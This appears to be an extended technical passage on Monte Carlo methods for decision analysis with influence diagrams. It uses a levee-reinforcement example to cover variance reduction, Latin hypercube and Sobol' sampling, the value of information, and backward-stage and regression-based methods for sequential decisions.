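For the levee left alone, the total variance is 457, of which the condition contributes 58 and the breach 399. Simulating the breach therefore creates about seven eighths of the variance, although the program already has the probability of a breach. Using that probability instead of simulating the breach removes this part of the variance and doesn't change the average.

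| Method | Standard error of the difference with 1,000 draws | Chance of a wrong choice | Draws for a 5% chance of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws for each option | 0.75 | 14% | 2,350 |
| Shared random numbers | 0.60 | 9% | 1,550 |
| Breach replaced by its probability | 0.24 | 0.04% | 240 |

With the last method, the wrong option looks cheaper only if fewer than 158 of the 1,000 simulated levees are weak, whereas the expected number is 200. Averaging over the levee's condition as well would give the exact answer. In a large diagram, a sensible compromise is to sum over the nodes where that is easy and sample the rest.

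The averaged costs are suitable only for estimating a mean. If the levee is left alone, the conditional value-at-risk for the worst 5% of cases is 96, since a breach occurs in 4.8 of those 5 percentage points. An analyst who calculated it from the averaged costs would get 20, a cost that never actually occurs. An authority with an exponential utility can still average out the breach, but it has to average the utilities instead of the costs.

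### A grid of options over one set of draws

Software can evaluate a whole table of options using the same random draws. In Analytica, the user replaces a decision's single value with a list, and the program calculates every result for each item on the list. If two decisions have lists, it calculates every combination. The draws form another dimension of the table, so the program can average over them to get the mean cost of each combination. A quantity that no decision influences keeps the same sampled values across the whole table. For an event that the decisions do influence, such as a breach, the analyst should check that the options also share random numbers.

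Morgan and Henrion (1990), in *Analytica*, use the example of a factory that emits TXC, a potentially toxic chemical. The factory's owner can reduce emissions by any fraction, and the total cost is the cost of the controls plus the value of the lives lost. Their table has one sampled cost for each combination of draw and reduction level. The average cost is lowest at a reduction of about 0.7. If every uncertain input is instead fixed at its median, the best reduction appears to be only about 0.3.

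Morgan and Henrion attribute the change to the treatment of uncertainty. At low reductions, the cost depends mostly on people's exposure to TXC and its toxicity, both of which are very uncertain. A few draws with very high damage pull the average cost well above the median. Some of the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 probably comes from using medians in the single calculation, since using means would have captured at least part of those high values.

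The grid grows quickly as decisions are added. Four decisions with three actions each make 81 combinations, and ten make 59,049. With 1,000 draws, the program would have to calculate about 59 million costs for the ten decisions. Analytica's *Parametric analysis* advises against varying more than three or four inputs together, mainly because people can't make sense of the results.

More seriously, a grid built from lists of actions contains only fixed combinations, so it leaves out every policy that reacts to what the authority learns. For the levee, the grid is the first four rows of the table below. The standard errors are for 1,000 draws.

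| Option | Expected cost | Standard error | Standard error with the breach averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey, leave alone | 4.8 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| No survey, reinforce | 4.0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Survey, leave alone | 5.0 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Survey, reinforce | 4.2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Survey, reinforce only if the report is "weak" | 2.36 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Survey, reinforce only if the report is "sound" | 6.84 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

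In the first four rows, the survey looks like a waste of 0.2, and more draws won't change that, because those expected costs are correct. The analyst has to add the rules in the last two rows to the list. At a decision node, the program then looks up the action for the simulated report, which takes little extra computation. The best policy has an expected cost of 2.36, which backward elimination also found. This is so far below 4.0 that 1,000 draws would almost always identify the best policy.

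Listing every policy is practical only in a problem as small as this one. In larger problems, the program has to find the best action stage by stage.

### Choosing before or after the uncertainty is resolved

The program can get another low number from the same draws by choosing the cheapest option in each draw and then averaging the costs, instead of averaging first and then choosing. This number is easy to misread. With the breach averaged out, it is 1.6, the same as the exact calculation gives if the program minimises before averaging over the levee's condition.

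The program can use the condition it has just drawn, but an authority that doesn't know the condition can't achieve this cost. Analytica's *Optimizing with Uncertainty* describes both calculations, using the example of an airline that sets its fare and number of planes while demand is uncertain. If the airline has to commit now, the program should search once for the plan with the highest average profit. If the airline can wait until it knows the demand, the program should find the best plan for each draw and average the profits.

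The levee's three figures, 4.0, 2.36 and 1.6, differ in what the authority knows when it decides whether to reinforce:

$$\min_a E[C(a,w)]=4.0$$

$$0.2+E_r\Big[\min_a E[C(a,w)\mid r]\Big]=2.36$$

$$E_w\Big[\min_a C(a,w)\Big]=1.6$$

Here a is the reinforcement decision, r is the report, w is the levee's condition, and C(a, w) is the cost of the works plus the expected cost of a breach. In the first line, the authority chooses one action whatever the condition. In the second, it pays 0.2 for the survey and chooses an action for each possible report. In the third, it chooses an action for each true condition. Apart from the price of the information, learning more before choosing cannot raise the expected cost, because the authority can ignore what it has learned.

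The expected cost is 4.0 if the authority has to order the works before a survey could be finished, and 2.36 if there is time for one. No survey or series of surveys can bring the expected cost below 1.6.

The expected value of perfect information is the difference between the first figure and the last:

$$EVPI=\min_a E[C(a,w)]-E_w\Big[\min_a C(a,w)\Big]=4.0-1.6=2.4$$

This equals the 2.4 million euros that an information arc from Condition to Reinforce? was worth in the exact solution. An analyst can use it to reject any survey that costs more than that, without checking the survey's accuracy. Estimating the figure also takes little computation. Perfect information saves 3 million euros if the levee is sound and nothing if it is weak, so with 1,000 shared draws and the breach averaged out, the standard error is only 0.04 million.

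The value of perfect information depends on what the information is about. If the program also draws the breach before picking the cheapest option, it chooses as though the authority knew whether the levee would breach. The average cost then falls to 1.11 if the two actions share random numbers. If each action has its own random number for the breach, the average cost falls to 0.19, because a levee that would breach if left alone would almost always hold after reinforcement. The levee table doesn't show which assumption is right, so perfect information about the breach could be worth 2.9 or 3.8.

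Counting how often each action is best can also mislead. Leaving the levee alone is cheaper in the 80% of draws where the levee is sound, but it is the worse choice for an authority without a survey, because it saves 3 in each of those draws and loses 16 in each of the others. Analytica's guide warns that optimising each draw separately doesn't identify the best decision under uncertainty.

The guide also allows the user to replace the average with a percentile, such as the median. This can be dangerous when disasters are rare. Both breach probabilities are below 5%, so the 95th percentile of the cost is 0 if the authority leaves the levee alone and 3 if it reinforces it. An authority that minimised this percentile would do nothing, even though a breach costs 100.

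### Early sampling methods for influence diagrams

In principle, any program that simulates a Bayesian network can also solve an influence diagram. The analyst fixes the decisions, estimates the expected utility, and repeats this for the other options. *Decision Analysis by Augmented Probability Simulation*, a 1999 paper by Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua, credits this observation to Pearl and to Gregory Cooper.

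Cooper (2013), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, which dates from 1988, turns the decisions into ordinary chance nodes and the value node into a yes-or-no event V. The probability of "yes" is the utility U on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$P(V=\text{yes})=\frac{U-U_{\min}}{U_{\max}-U_{\min}}$$

The action with the highest probability of "yes" then also has the highest expected utility. In one example, a finding raises the probability of a disease from 0.40 to 0.62. One action is worth 4 if the patient has the disease and −1 otherwise, and the other is worth −3 with the disease and 7 without it. After the finding, the first action has the higher expected value, about 2.1 compared with 0.8.

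The trick lets an analyst reuse existing software, but it can add noise. For the levee without a survey, the probability of "yes" is 0.953 for leaving it alone and 0.961 for reinforcing it. If the program also draws V, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.75 to 0.93, and the chance of a wrong choice rises from 14% to about 20%. The analyst can avoid this added noise by recording the probability of "yes" in each draw instead of drawing V.

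Cooper thought sampling was promising where many interacting causes connect a disease to a symptom, because an exact method might take exponentially long. He also saw its main weakness, which is that the simplest sampling method discards every draw that contradicts the evidence. If the authority already has the report "weak", the method keeps 26% of draws, which is acceptable. But if the authority has ten independent reports on the same levee, five "weak" and five "sound" in a particular order, only about one draw in 170,000 matches them.

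Likelihood weighting keeps all the draws. The program fixes the evidence at its observed value, draws everything else, and weights each draw by the probability of the evidence given the values drawn. If the report is "weak", a draw with a weak levee gets a weight of 0.9 and a draw with a sound levee gets 0.1. Out of 1,000 draws, about 200 have a weak levee, with a total weight of 180, and 800 have a sound one, with a total weight of 80. This gives the correct probability that the levee is weak, 180/260 = 0.692.

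Ortiz and Kaelbling (2013), in *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Estimation in Structured Domains*, a paper from 2000, point out that this method takes no account of the utilities when it decides what to draw. For each action a and observation o, the program has to estimate

$$V_o(a)=\sum_z P(z,o\mid a)\,U(z,o,a)$$

where z stands for everything the decision maker hasn't observed. Importance sampling draws z from some other distribution f and divides each term by f(z) to correct for the change. The best f is proportional to the terms themselves. With costs in place of utilities, the sum for leaving the levee alone after the report "weak" is 0.18 × 20 + 0.08 × 1 = 3.68, and weak levees account for 98% of it. A program that drew a weak levee 98% of the time would get the same corrected value, 3.68, in every draw and have no random error at all.

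Choosing the ideal sampling distribution in advance would require knowing the value being estimated. Ortiz and Kaelbling therefore start from the original probabilities and adjust them after each draw. They tested several ways of doing so on an invented problem about a computer mouse, with 40 runs of each. Two versions had a significantly smaller average squared error than likelihood weighting after 50, 150 and 250 draws, even though likelihood weighting got twice as many draws because each one takes less computation. One version reduces the variance directly, and the other reduces the squared distance from the ideal distribution. The test covered only the value of one action after one observation, so it didn't measure how often the methods would choose the right action.

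Ortiz and Kaelbling (2000), in *Sampling Methods for Action Selection in Influence Diagrams*, address that question. They derive the number of draws that guarantees a nearly optimal action with a chosen probability. Guarantees that hold for any distribution are expensive. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, uses only the gap Δ between two options and the range R of their costs:

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le e^{-m\Delta^2/R^2}$$

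For the levee, Δ is 0.8 and R is 100, so keeping the chance of a wrong choice below 5% takes about 46,800 draws per option. The normal approximation gave only 2,350.

Ortiz and Kaelbling reduce the number of samples in two ways. A sequential version examines the results as they arrive and can stop early. A heuristic version saves far more samples because it does not require equally good estimates for every action. Among the six levee policies, for example, the program can soon stop sampling the one that reinforces only after a "sound" report, because it is clearly bad. With more options, more comparisons can go wrong. Chien, Stechert and Mutz note that the confidence in a comparison of two options is well understood, but that how to guarantee confidence in a whole selection or ranking is less clear. The lowest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low.

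Bielza, Müller and Ríos Insua treat the action itself as random. Their program draws actions and uncertain quantities together, from a distribution proportional to the probability of each outcome times its utility. The best action is the one that appears most often. Utility has to be positive, so for the levee it could be 103 minus the cost. Reinforcing would then appear in 50.2% of draws and leaving the levee alone in 49.8%. Even if the draws were independent, the analyst would need about 164,000 of them to be 95% sure of telling the two apart. The method is better suited to decisions with a continuous range of actions, such as the height of a levee, where the analyst can't list every option and sample each one separately.

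## Latin hypercube sampling

Among 1,000 independent draws, about 200 should have a weak levee, but the actual number usually lies between 175 and 225. Latin hypercube sampling makes it exactly 200 by spreading the draws evenly over the range of each input. It leaves only the combinations of inputs to chance. McKay, Beckman and Conover proposed the method in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (2000, first published in 1979) for computer models that were too slow to run many times. A single run of some models took several hours on the fastest computers of the time.

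### The algorithm

An input here is any uncertain quantity that the program draws, and n is the number of draws.

1. Cut the range of each input into n slices, each with probability 1/n.
2. Draw one random value from each slice.
3. Shuffle the n values of each input, separately from those of the other inputs.
4. Combine the first value of every input into the first draw, the second values into the second draw, and so on.

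A program can do all this with one formula for the random number of input j in draw i:

$$u_{ij}=\frac{\pi_j(i)-1+V_{ij}}{n}$$

Here π_j is a random ordering of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and V_ij is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The program then converts u_ij into a value of the input, as it does for independent draws.

This is a Latin hypercube with n = 5 for two inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1:

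| Draw | Slice of X₁ | X₁ | Slice of X₂ | X₂ | X₁X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.91 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

A Latin hypercube sample of five draws has exactly one value of each input in each fifth of that input's range. Five draws are enough to do this even with ten inputs, whereas a full grid with five values for each input would need almost ten million.

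The average of the products in the last column is 0.25, which is the correct mean, but this is luck, because slicing controls the values of each input but not how they pair up. The average would have been 0.32 if the shuffle had put both inputs in increasing order, and 0.17 if it had put them in opposite orders.

### What slicing removes

We can split any function f of independent inputs into three parts:

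$$f(x)=\mu+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+r(x)$$

Here μ is the mean, and f_j is the effect of input j alone, averaged over the other inputs. The remainder r contains the interactions, which depend on two or more inputs together. The variance σ² of f is the sum of the variances σ_j² of the single-input effects and the variance of r.

In 1987 Stein proved, in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*, that for large n the variance of the estimated mean is

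$$\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{LHS}}\approx\frac1n\Big(\sigma^2-\sum_j\sigma_j^2\Big)$$

Each slice of each input supplies exactly one value, so the sample average of each single-input effect f_j is almost exact and adds almost no error. Interactions still add error because they depend on how the inputs' values are paired, which is random.

The product of two uniform inputs splits into

$$X_1X_2=\tfrac14+\tfrac12\big(X_1-\tfrac12\big)+\tfrac12\big(X_2-\tfrac12\big)+\big(X_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(X_2-\tfrac12\big)$$

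The two single-input effects each have a variance of 3/144 and the interaction has 1/144, for a total of 7/144. Latin hypercube sampling reduces the variance per draw from 7/144 to about 1/144, so 1,000 draws are about as accurate as 7,000 independent ones.

Latin hypercube sampling does no better than simple random sampling on the function (X₁ − ½)(X₂ − ½). The function averages to zero over either input when the other is held fixed, so neither input has any effect alone and all the variance comes from their interaction.

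Latin hypercube sampling can be slightly worse than independent sampling. Its variance is never more than σ²/(n − 1), the variance from n − 1 independent draws (Owen, 1998, *Monte Carlo Extension of Quasi-Monte Carlo*). With five draws, the variance for (X₁ − ½)(X₂ − ½) is 23% higher than with independent sampling, close to the limit of 25%. With 1,000 draws, the excess is at most 0.1%.

McKay and colleagues had already proved that the variance can't be higher than with independent sampling if increasing any one input always moves the result in one direction. They tested the method on a model of a water-filled pipe that bursts and loses pressure, with four uncertain inputs and 16 runs per sample. Over 50 repetitions, the standard deviation of the estimated mean pressure was about a quarter of that for independent sampling, which would need roughly 16 times as many runs to match it.

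Latin hypercube sampling can lose its advantage over independent sampling when the result depends mainly on interactions among many inputs. Boschini and Gerosa (2026), in *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, estimated the share of black-hole mergers that gravitational-wave detectors would pick up. They used 15 inputs, including masses, spins and sky position, and repeated the estimate 200 times with 994,009 draws each. The variance was 0.96 times that of independent sampling, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Only 1.7% of the variance came from single inputs, while 86% came from interactions among three or more.

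### The levee with 1,000 slices

The levee program uses separate random numbers for the condition, the report and the breach. Slicing each of them into 1,000 parts changes the standard errors as follows:

| Option | Breach | Independent draws | Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|---|
| No survey, reinforce | Simulated | 0.31 | 0 |
| No survey, leave alone | Simulated | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| No survey, leave alone | Averaged out | 0.24 | 0 |
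| Survey, reinforce only if the report is "weak" | Averaged out | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A reinforced levee breaches if its breach number is below 0.01, and exactly 10 of the 1,000 numbers are. (This works only with enough slices. With 50 draws there would be one breach or none, because slicing doesn't make rare events any more frequent.)

If the authority leaves the levee alone, those 10 numbers again result in a breach whatever the levee's condition. Another 190 lie between 0.01 and 0.20 and result in a breach only when paired with a weak levee. On average 38 of them are, but the pairing makes this count vary by about 5. When both options use the same draws, the chance of wrongly preferring to leave the levee alone falls from 9% to about 5%.

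If the program averages over whether the levee breaches, the levee's condition is the only random quantity left. Exactly 200 of the sampled levees are weak, so the estimated cost is 4.8, with no error. The estimate for the survey policy still has some error because the survey misses a weak levee only when a weak condition is paired with a wrong report, and the pairing is random.

The benefit of Latin hypercube sampling also depends on how the analyst defines the inputs. In *The Last Expectation*, Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026) estimated what a measurement of a structure's strength is worth to an owner who can either maintain the structure or do nothing. They compared the methods over 250 repetitions of 100 draws. Applying Latin hypercube sampling to the measurement itself clearly reduced the error of one of their two estimators, and reduced the other's by less. They then divided the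 strength into five independent parts with the same total. The value of the measurement stayed the same, but Latin hypercube sampling of the separate parts was hardly better than independent sampling. Importance sampling did much better in this version, cutting the error from 398 to 122 at one maintenance cost.

### Estimating the error

The usual standard error, s/√n, assumes independent draws. Draws in a Latin hypercube are not independent, because each slice gets only one value. When the levee is left alone and the breach is averaged out, the formula gives a standard error of 0.24 although the estimate is exact. An analyst who relied on the formula would take unnecessary draws.

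The analyst can estimate the standard error by generating several independent Latin hypercubes and averaging the results within each one (Giles, 2013, *Monte Carlo methods*). Because the hypercubes are independent, the analyst can apply the usual formula to their averages instead of to single draws. The standard error is the standard deviation of these averages divided by the square root of the number of hypercubes.

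To compare two options, the program uses the same hypercubes for both and applies this formula to the difference between them in each replicate. With ten replicates, the standard error is uncertain by about a quarter, so a 95% confidence interval should extend 2.26 standard errors on each side instead of 2.

Dividing a fixed number of draws among replicates can increase the error. For a smooth function with no interactions, the error of a single hypercube shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), so the average of ten hypercubes of 100 draws has ten times the error of one hypercube of 1,000. For a function that consists only of interactions, dividing the draws barely changes the error. Owen advises using few replicates with many draws each, since replicates of one draw would be independent sampling.

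### Adding draws

An analyst can't add draws to a Latin hypercube one at a time after looking at the results, as they can with independent sampling. A sixth draw for the table above would require six slices per input instead of five. The existing X₂ values 0.51 and 0.64 would then both fall in the fourth slice, while the second and fifth would be empty, and one new value could fill only one of them.

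Doubling the number of draws is one way to extend a Latin hypercube sample. The program cuts every slice in half, so each old value occupies one half and the new draws can fill the empty halves. Adding a complete replicate each time is simpler and also improves the estimate of the error. A method that stops early when one option is clearly best can therefore check its results after each replicate.

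### Correlated inputs

The random shuffle treats inputs as independent, so for the levee whose breach probability and loss rise together, an ordinary Latin hypercube would give an expected loss of 5 instead of the correct 7.

An influence diagram often avoids the problem. If an arrow connects two quantities, the program can slice the independent random numbers used to generate them, then use the first quantity's value when it converts the second random number into a value for the second quantity. Boschini and Gerosa did this for the masses of two merging black holes, because the range of the smaller mass depends on the larger mass.

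If the analyst knows only a correlation, a 1982 method by Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover replaces the random shuffle. The program generates a second table of random numbers with the desired correlation, then rearranges each input's values to match the rank order of the corresponding column, so that the smallest value goes where the smallest number is. This changes only the pairing, so every slice still has one value.

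The same technique can remove accidental correlations between independent inputs. With 100 draws, a random shuffle typically produces a rank correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. In the five-draw table the correlation happens to be exactly zero, which is why the average product was so accurate.

A single correlation doesn't show how often two inputs are extreme at the same time, which may matter most in a flood. To model this, the analyst needs a copula, a joint distribution for the uniform random numbers behind the inputs. The program draws n sets of numbers from the copula and ranks them separately for each input. It then replaces each number with a value from the slice of the same rank.

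### Comparison with quasi-Monte Carlo

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods place points in a deliberate pattern that fills the gaps. The simplest sequence, for one input, counts in binary and writes each number's digits in reverse after the binary point, which gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125, 0.625 and so on. Sobol' sequences extend the idea to many inputs. For two inputs, a Latin hypercube of 32 points puts one point in each of 32 vertical strips and one in each of 32 horizontal strips. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) gives an example in which 32 quasi-Monte Carlo points do the same and are also spread evenly over four grids of rectangles with shapes between those of the two sets of strips.

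Without randomness, the points would give no estimate of the error, so programs scramble the points' digits at random, which keeps the even spacing, and compare replicates. Owen suggests ten replicates of a scrambled Sobol' sequence as a reasonable default. The number of points in each replicate should be a power of two, because 1,000 points can be much less accurate than 1,024 and may be worse than 512. Skipping the first point can also reduce accuracy.

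Roy (2026), in *LAT*, compared these methods while testing a new sampling design. The table gives root-mean-square errors over 99 repetitions, in thousandths. All columns except the last are for 1,000 draws.

| Function | Inputs | Independent | Latin hypercube | Sobol' | Sobol', 1,024 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | 5 | 34 | 0.037 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| Equally important inputs, weak interactions | 5 | 4.7 | 0.36 | 0.074 | 0.0094 |
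| A few dominant inputs | 5 | 13 | 3.3 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Interactions only | 3 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The first and last rows agree with Stein's result. Latin hypercube sampling reduces the error about 900-fold when there are no interactions, and hardly at all when there are only interactions. Sobol' points are better in the other three rows, even though 1,000 is an unfavourable number of points for them.

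Roy also tested five engineering formulas with six to ten inputs. With 1,000 draws, Latin hypercube sampling reduced the variance by factors of 1.9 to 160, and Sobol' points reduced it by factors of 3.3 to 3,700. Both methods reduced the variance least for the position of a robot arm, which depends on all its inputs jointly.

Latin hypercube sampling can still outperform Sobol' points when there are many inputs and few draws. Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2015) found this in *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* for functions of 100 equally important inputs with weak interactions, although Sobol' points did better in larger samples. They consider such functions uncommon, because a few inputs usually dominate, and they recommend Sobol' points when the type of function is unknown.

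That advice needs some caution for influence diagrams, because most of the functions in these comparisons are smooth, while a breach either happens or doesn't and the cost jumps from 0 to 100. When Roy tried a function that jumps between 0 and 1 across a slanted plane, Sobol' points lost most of their advantage, and the new design came within a factor of 1.35 of them. Averaging out the breach removes the jump it causes, so it can make Sobol' points more effective.

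## Sampling when later actions depend on what is learned

Better sampling makes the estimate for each policy more accurate, but the analyst still has to list the policies. The levee decision has only six because a survey report is either "weak" or "sound". If the survey gave a reading on a continuous scale, there would be infinitely many policies. The analyst couldn't list them all, so the program would have to find the best response to each reading.

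To do this, it needs a conditional expectation, the expected cost of an action given what the authority has observed. Leaving the levee alone has an expected cost of 14.15 after the report "weak" and 1.51 after the report "sound", so the authority should reinforce it, for 4.0, only after "weak". An average over all the draws combines the two expected costs into 4.8, which makes reinforcing look better even after "sound".

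### Simulations inside simulations

Nested simulation is the brute-force way to estimate a conditional expectation. The program draws an observation, such as a report. It then runs a second simulation inside the first, which draws everything the authority still doesn't know, given that observation, and averages the cost of each action. The program records the lowest average and goes on to the next observation. With m observations and n inner draws for each, the estimated expected cost is

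$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_a\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}C(a,z_{ij})$$

where z_ij is the inner draw j for observation i.

With 1,000 observations and 1,000 inner draws for each, two stages take a million draws. If another observation and decision follow, each inner draw needs 1,000 draws of its own, for a total of a billion, and ten stages would take 10³⁰.

Reducing the number of inner draws causes an error that more outer draws can't remove. Suppose the program simulates only ten breaches or non-breaches for each action after the report "weak". If the levee is left alone, there is a 22% chance that none of the ten draws contains a breach, and the program then records a cost of zero. Over many repetitions, the lowest simulated cost averages about 3.0, although the best action has a true average cost of 4.0. The program would also recommend leaving the levee alone about a quarter of the time, so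 an authority that followed it after a "weak" report would pay about 6.6 on average.

A nested simulation repeats much of its work. The levee example has only two possible reports, so 1,000 outer draws would run one inner calculation about 260 times and the other about 740 times. The program could instead do each calculation once, with many draws, and store the result.

### Working backwards with samples

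*Multistage Monte Carlo Method for Solving Influence Diagrams Using Local Computation* (Charnes and Shenoy, 2004) uses this idea to solve a diagram from the last decision to the first. Backward elimination works in the same order, but this method uses sampled averages instead of exact ones. In the paper's example, an oil prospector can pay $10,000 for a seismic test and then decide whether to drill, which costs $70,000. If he drills, he sees how much oil there is. He can then spend another $20,000 to try to extract more oil through secondary recovery, which brings in $0, $30,000 or $50,000.

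| | Dry well | Wet well | Soaking well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Revenue before secondary recovery | $0 | $120,000 | $270,000 |
| Probability that the test shows no structure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability that it shows an open structure | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Probability that it shows a closed structure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average revenue from secondary recovery | Not available | $17,000 | $25,000 |

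The program takes the three decisions in reverse order:

1. **Secondary recovery.** The program draws the extra revenue about 146,000 times for a wet well and about as often for a soaking one. After subtracting the cost, it finds an average loss of $2,891 for the wet well and an average gain of $5,036 for the soaking one. It stores the rule "only if the well is soaking", together with the value of following it.
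2. **Drilling.** The program draws the amount of oil and then a test result that depends on it, about 193,000 times. It sorts the draws by test result and averages the profit from drilling in each group. The averages are −$30,230 for no structure, $34,302 for an open structure and $90,063 for a closed one. Another 45,200 draws give $21,145 for drilling without a test. The prospector should therefore drill unless a test shows no structure.
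3. **Testing.** The program draws about 109,000 new test results, looks up the stored value of each, and subtracts the price of the test. The average is $23,649, compared with $21,145 without a test, so the prospector should buy the test.

This is the best policy, and its exact expected profit is $23,400.

The program draws the oil first and the test result second, following the arrows in the diagram. Among the draws with a given test result, dry, wet and soaking wells appear in roughly the proportions that Bayes' rule would give, so the program never has to apply the rule. The total number of draws is the sum of the draws at each stage, not their product. The whole solution took about 640,000 draws, while a nested simulation of three stages with only 1,000 draws at each needs a billion.

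Errors in the stored values carry over to earlier decisions. Charnes and Shenoy prove that the variance of the final estimate is at most the sum of the variances they allow at each stage. To be 90% confident of being within $1,000 of the right answer, they allow a final standard error of $608. They use a trial run of 100 draws to find the noisiest stages and give those stages the largest share of the permitted variance.

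This rule requires more draws than necessary. To find out how many were enough, Charnes and Shenoy capped the number of draws per estimate and solved the problem 100 times at each cap. They counted the runs that found a policy with a true expected profit within $1,000 of the optimum.

| Maximum draws per estimate | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 56 |
| 200 | 62 |
| 400 | 63 |
| 800 | 67 |
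| 1,000 | 76 |
| 5,000 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 96 |

Almost all the failures were probably runs that skipped the test. The best policy without a test earns $21,000, only $2,400 less than the optimum, and with 100 draws the standard error of that estimate is over $10,000. A normal approximation that assumes this is the only possible mistake predicts success in 57% of runs with 100 draws and 96% with 10,000, very close to the actual results. Other mistakes matter less because getting secondary recovery wrong for one type of well costs less than $1,000, while drilling after a bad test result loses so much that even a small sample shows it. The 56% success rate with 100 draws is therefore hardly better than choosing at random whether to test, but wrongly skipping the test reduces expected profit by only about 10%.

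### Checking the policy on fresh draws

The estimate of $23,649 is $249 above the true value. Chance could explain a difference of that size, but the method also overestimates profits on average. At each stage, the program keeps the highest of several estimates, and an option is more likely to be the highest if its random error is positive. The nested simulation of the levee kept the lowest cost, so it underestimated costs on average. The bias is largest when the options are nearly equal, and it shrinks as the number of draws increases.

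The remedy is to hold the policy fixed and simulate it from beginning to end on fresh draws. These draws played no part in choosing the policy, so their average payoff is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected payoff. No policy can have a higher expected payoff than the best one, so this estimate is on average at or below the optimum. Charnes and Shenoy suggest averaging it with the original, high estimate to get closer to the optimum. A prospector who intends to follow the policy needs only the fresh estimate. If it is far below the original, the stages probably had too few draws.

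Charnes and Shenoy also solved a problem with 30 decisions, the pricing of a Bermudan put option. Its owner can sell a share at a fixed price on any one of a set of dates, and on each date must decide whether to sell or wait. A levee authority faces a similar choice when it can reinforce this year or wait for another report. The share price is continuous, so the program estimates the value of waiting at prices 25 cents apart and interpolates between them. For six options worth between $1.22 and $7.38, the average estimates were within about half a cent of published values. The work grew only in proportion to the number of dates.

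A grid of this kind is practical for one observed quantity. It had about 320 prices for a typical option. With three continuous readings instead of one price, it would have about 33 million points.

### Fitting a curve through the draws

Regression avoids the grid by fitting a curve that combines information from draws with similar readings. The program needs the curve because no two draws have exactly the same continuous reading, so it can't group draws with identical readings. Francis Longstaff and Eduardo Schwartz published the best-known version in 2001, also for options. It has become the standard method for options with several exercise dates, according to *The Longstaff–Schwartz algorithm for Lévy models* (2008).

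Suppose a sensor in another levee gives a reading x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The probability of a breach in the coming year is 0.1x⁴, and a breach costs 100 million euros. After seeing the reading, the authority can hire a temporary barrier for 2.3 million, which would certainly prevent a breach. The program can simulate readings and breaches but doesn't know the formula 0.1x⁴. (In a large diagram, this relationship would result from many nodes, and nobody would have a formula for it.)

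The program simulates many readings x_i, each with the cost C_i that follows if the authority does nothing. The analyst chooses some basis functions φ_k, such as 1, x and x². The program then finds the weights β_k that minimise the squared errors:

$$\sum_i\Big(C_i-\sum_k\beta_k\,\varphi_k(x_i)\Big)^2$$

Each simulated cost is either 0 or 100, but the fitted curve averages them and so estimates the expected cost at each reading. The authority should hire the barrier wherever the curve is above 2.3. If there are several decision dates, the program simulates complete histories and works backward from the last date. At each date, it uses the fitted curve to choose an action for each history, records the cost that follows, and then fits the curve for the previous date.

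The table shows the resulting rules when there are so many draws that the random error is negligible. Costs are in millions of euros.

| Fitted curve | Reading above which the authority hires the barrier | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.54 | 1.15 |
| With a term in x² | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| True curve | 0.69 | 1.03 |

Without the sensor, the best choice is never to hire the barrier, at an expected cost of 2.0. The straight line describes the risk poorly and even predicts negative costs for readings below 0.25. It still gives the authority most of the benefit, because the decision depends only on where the line crosses 2.3.

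More basis functions allow a closer fit but need more simulated histories. *Pricing Bermudan options using nonparametric regression* (2009) cites a result of Glasserman and Yu that the number of histories may have to grow exponentially with the number of functions. With ten readings instead of one, there are already 66 functions in a basis made up of a constant, the readings, their squares and their pairwise products. A form of regression called the LASSO can help by dropping functions that contribute little. In the numerical tests of *Simulation-based Value-at-Risk for Nonlinear Portfolios* (2019), a LASSO version of the Longstaff–Schwartz method did significantly better than nested simulation.

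Rare disasters make the curve harder to fit. In the sensor example, only about 20 of 1,000 draws contain a breach, so the position of the whole curve depends on those 20. If the program can calculate the probability of a breach in each draw, it should fit the curve to 100 times that probability instead of to simulated breaches.

Regression has its own version of the selection bias, because each simulated history helps determine the curve used to choose its action. *Leave-one-out least squares Monte Carlo algorithm for pricing Bermudan options* (2018) shows that this bias is roughly proportional to the number of basis functions divided by the number of histories, so doubling the histories roughly halves it. Leaving each history out when fitting the curve used to choose its action removes the bias, and so does testing the finished rule on new histories.

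### What a measurement is worth

The sensor lowers the expected cost from 2.0 to 1.03, so the authority should pay up to 0.97 million euros a year for it. A program can estimate this value from a single set of N draws. It fits a curve Ĉ_a for each action a, with the quantity that the authority might observe as x, and calculates

$$\min_a\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N C_{a,i}\;-\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\min_a\hat C_a(x_i)$$

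where C_{a,i} is the cost of action a in draw i. The first term is the cost of the best action without the observation. The second is the average cost when the authority can choose a different action for each reading. The reading can be an imperfect measurement, like the sensor's, or the true value of a parameter. Nested simulation would need a separate inner simulation for every reading.

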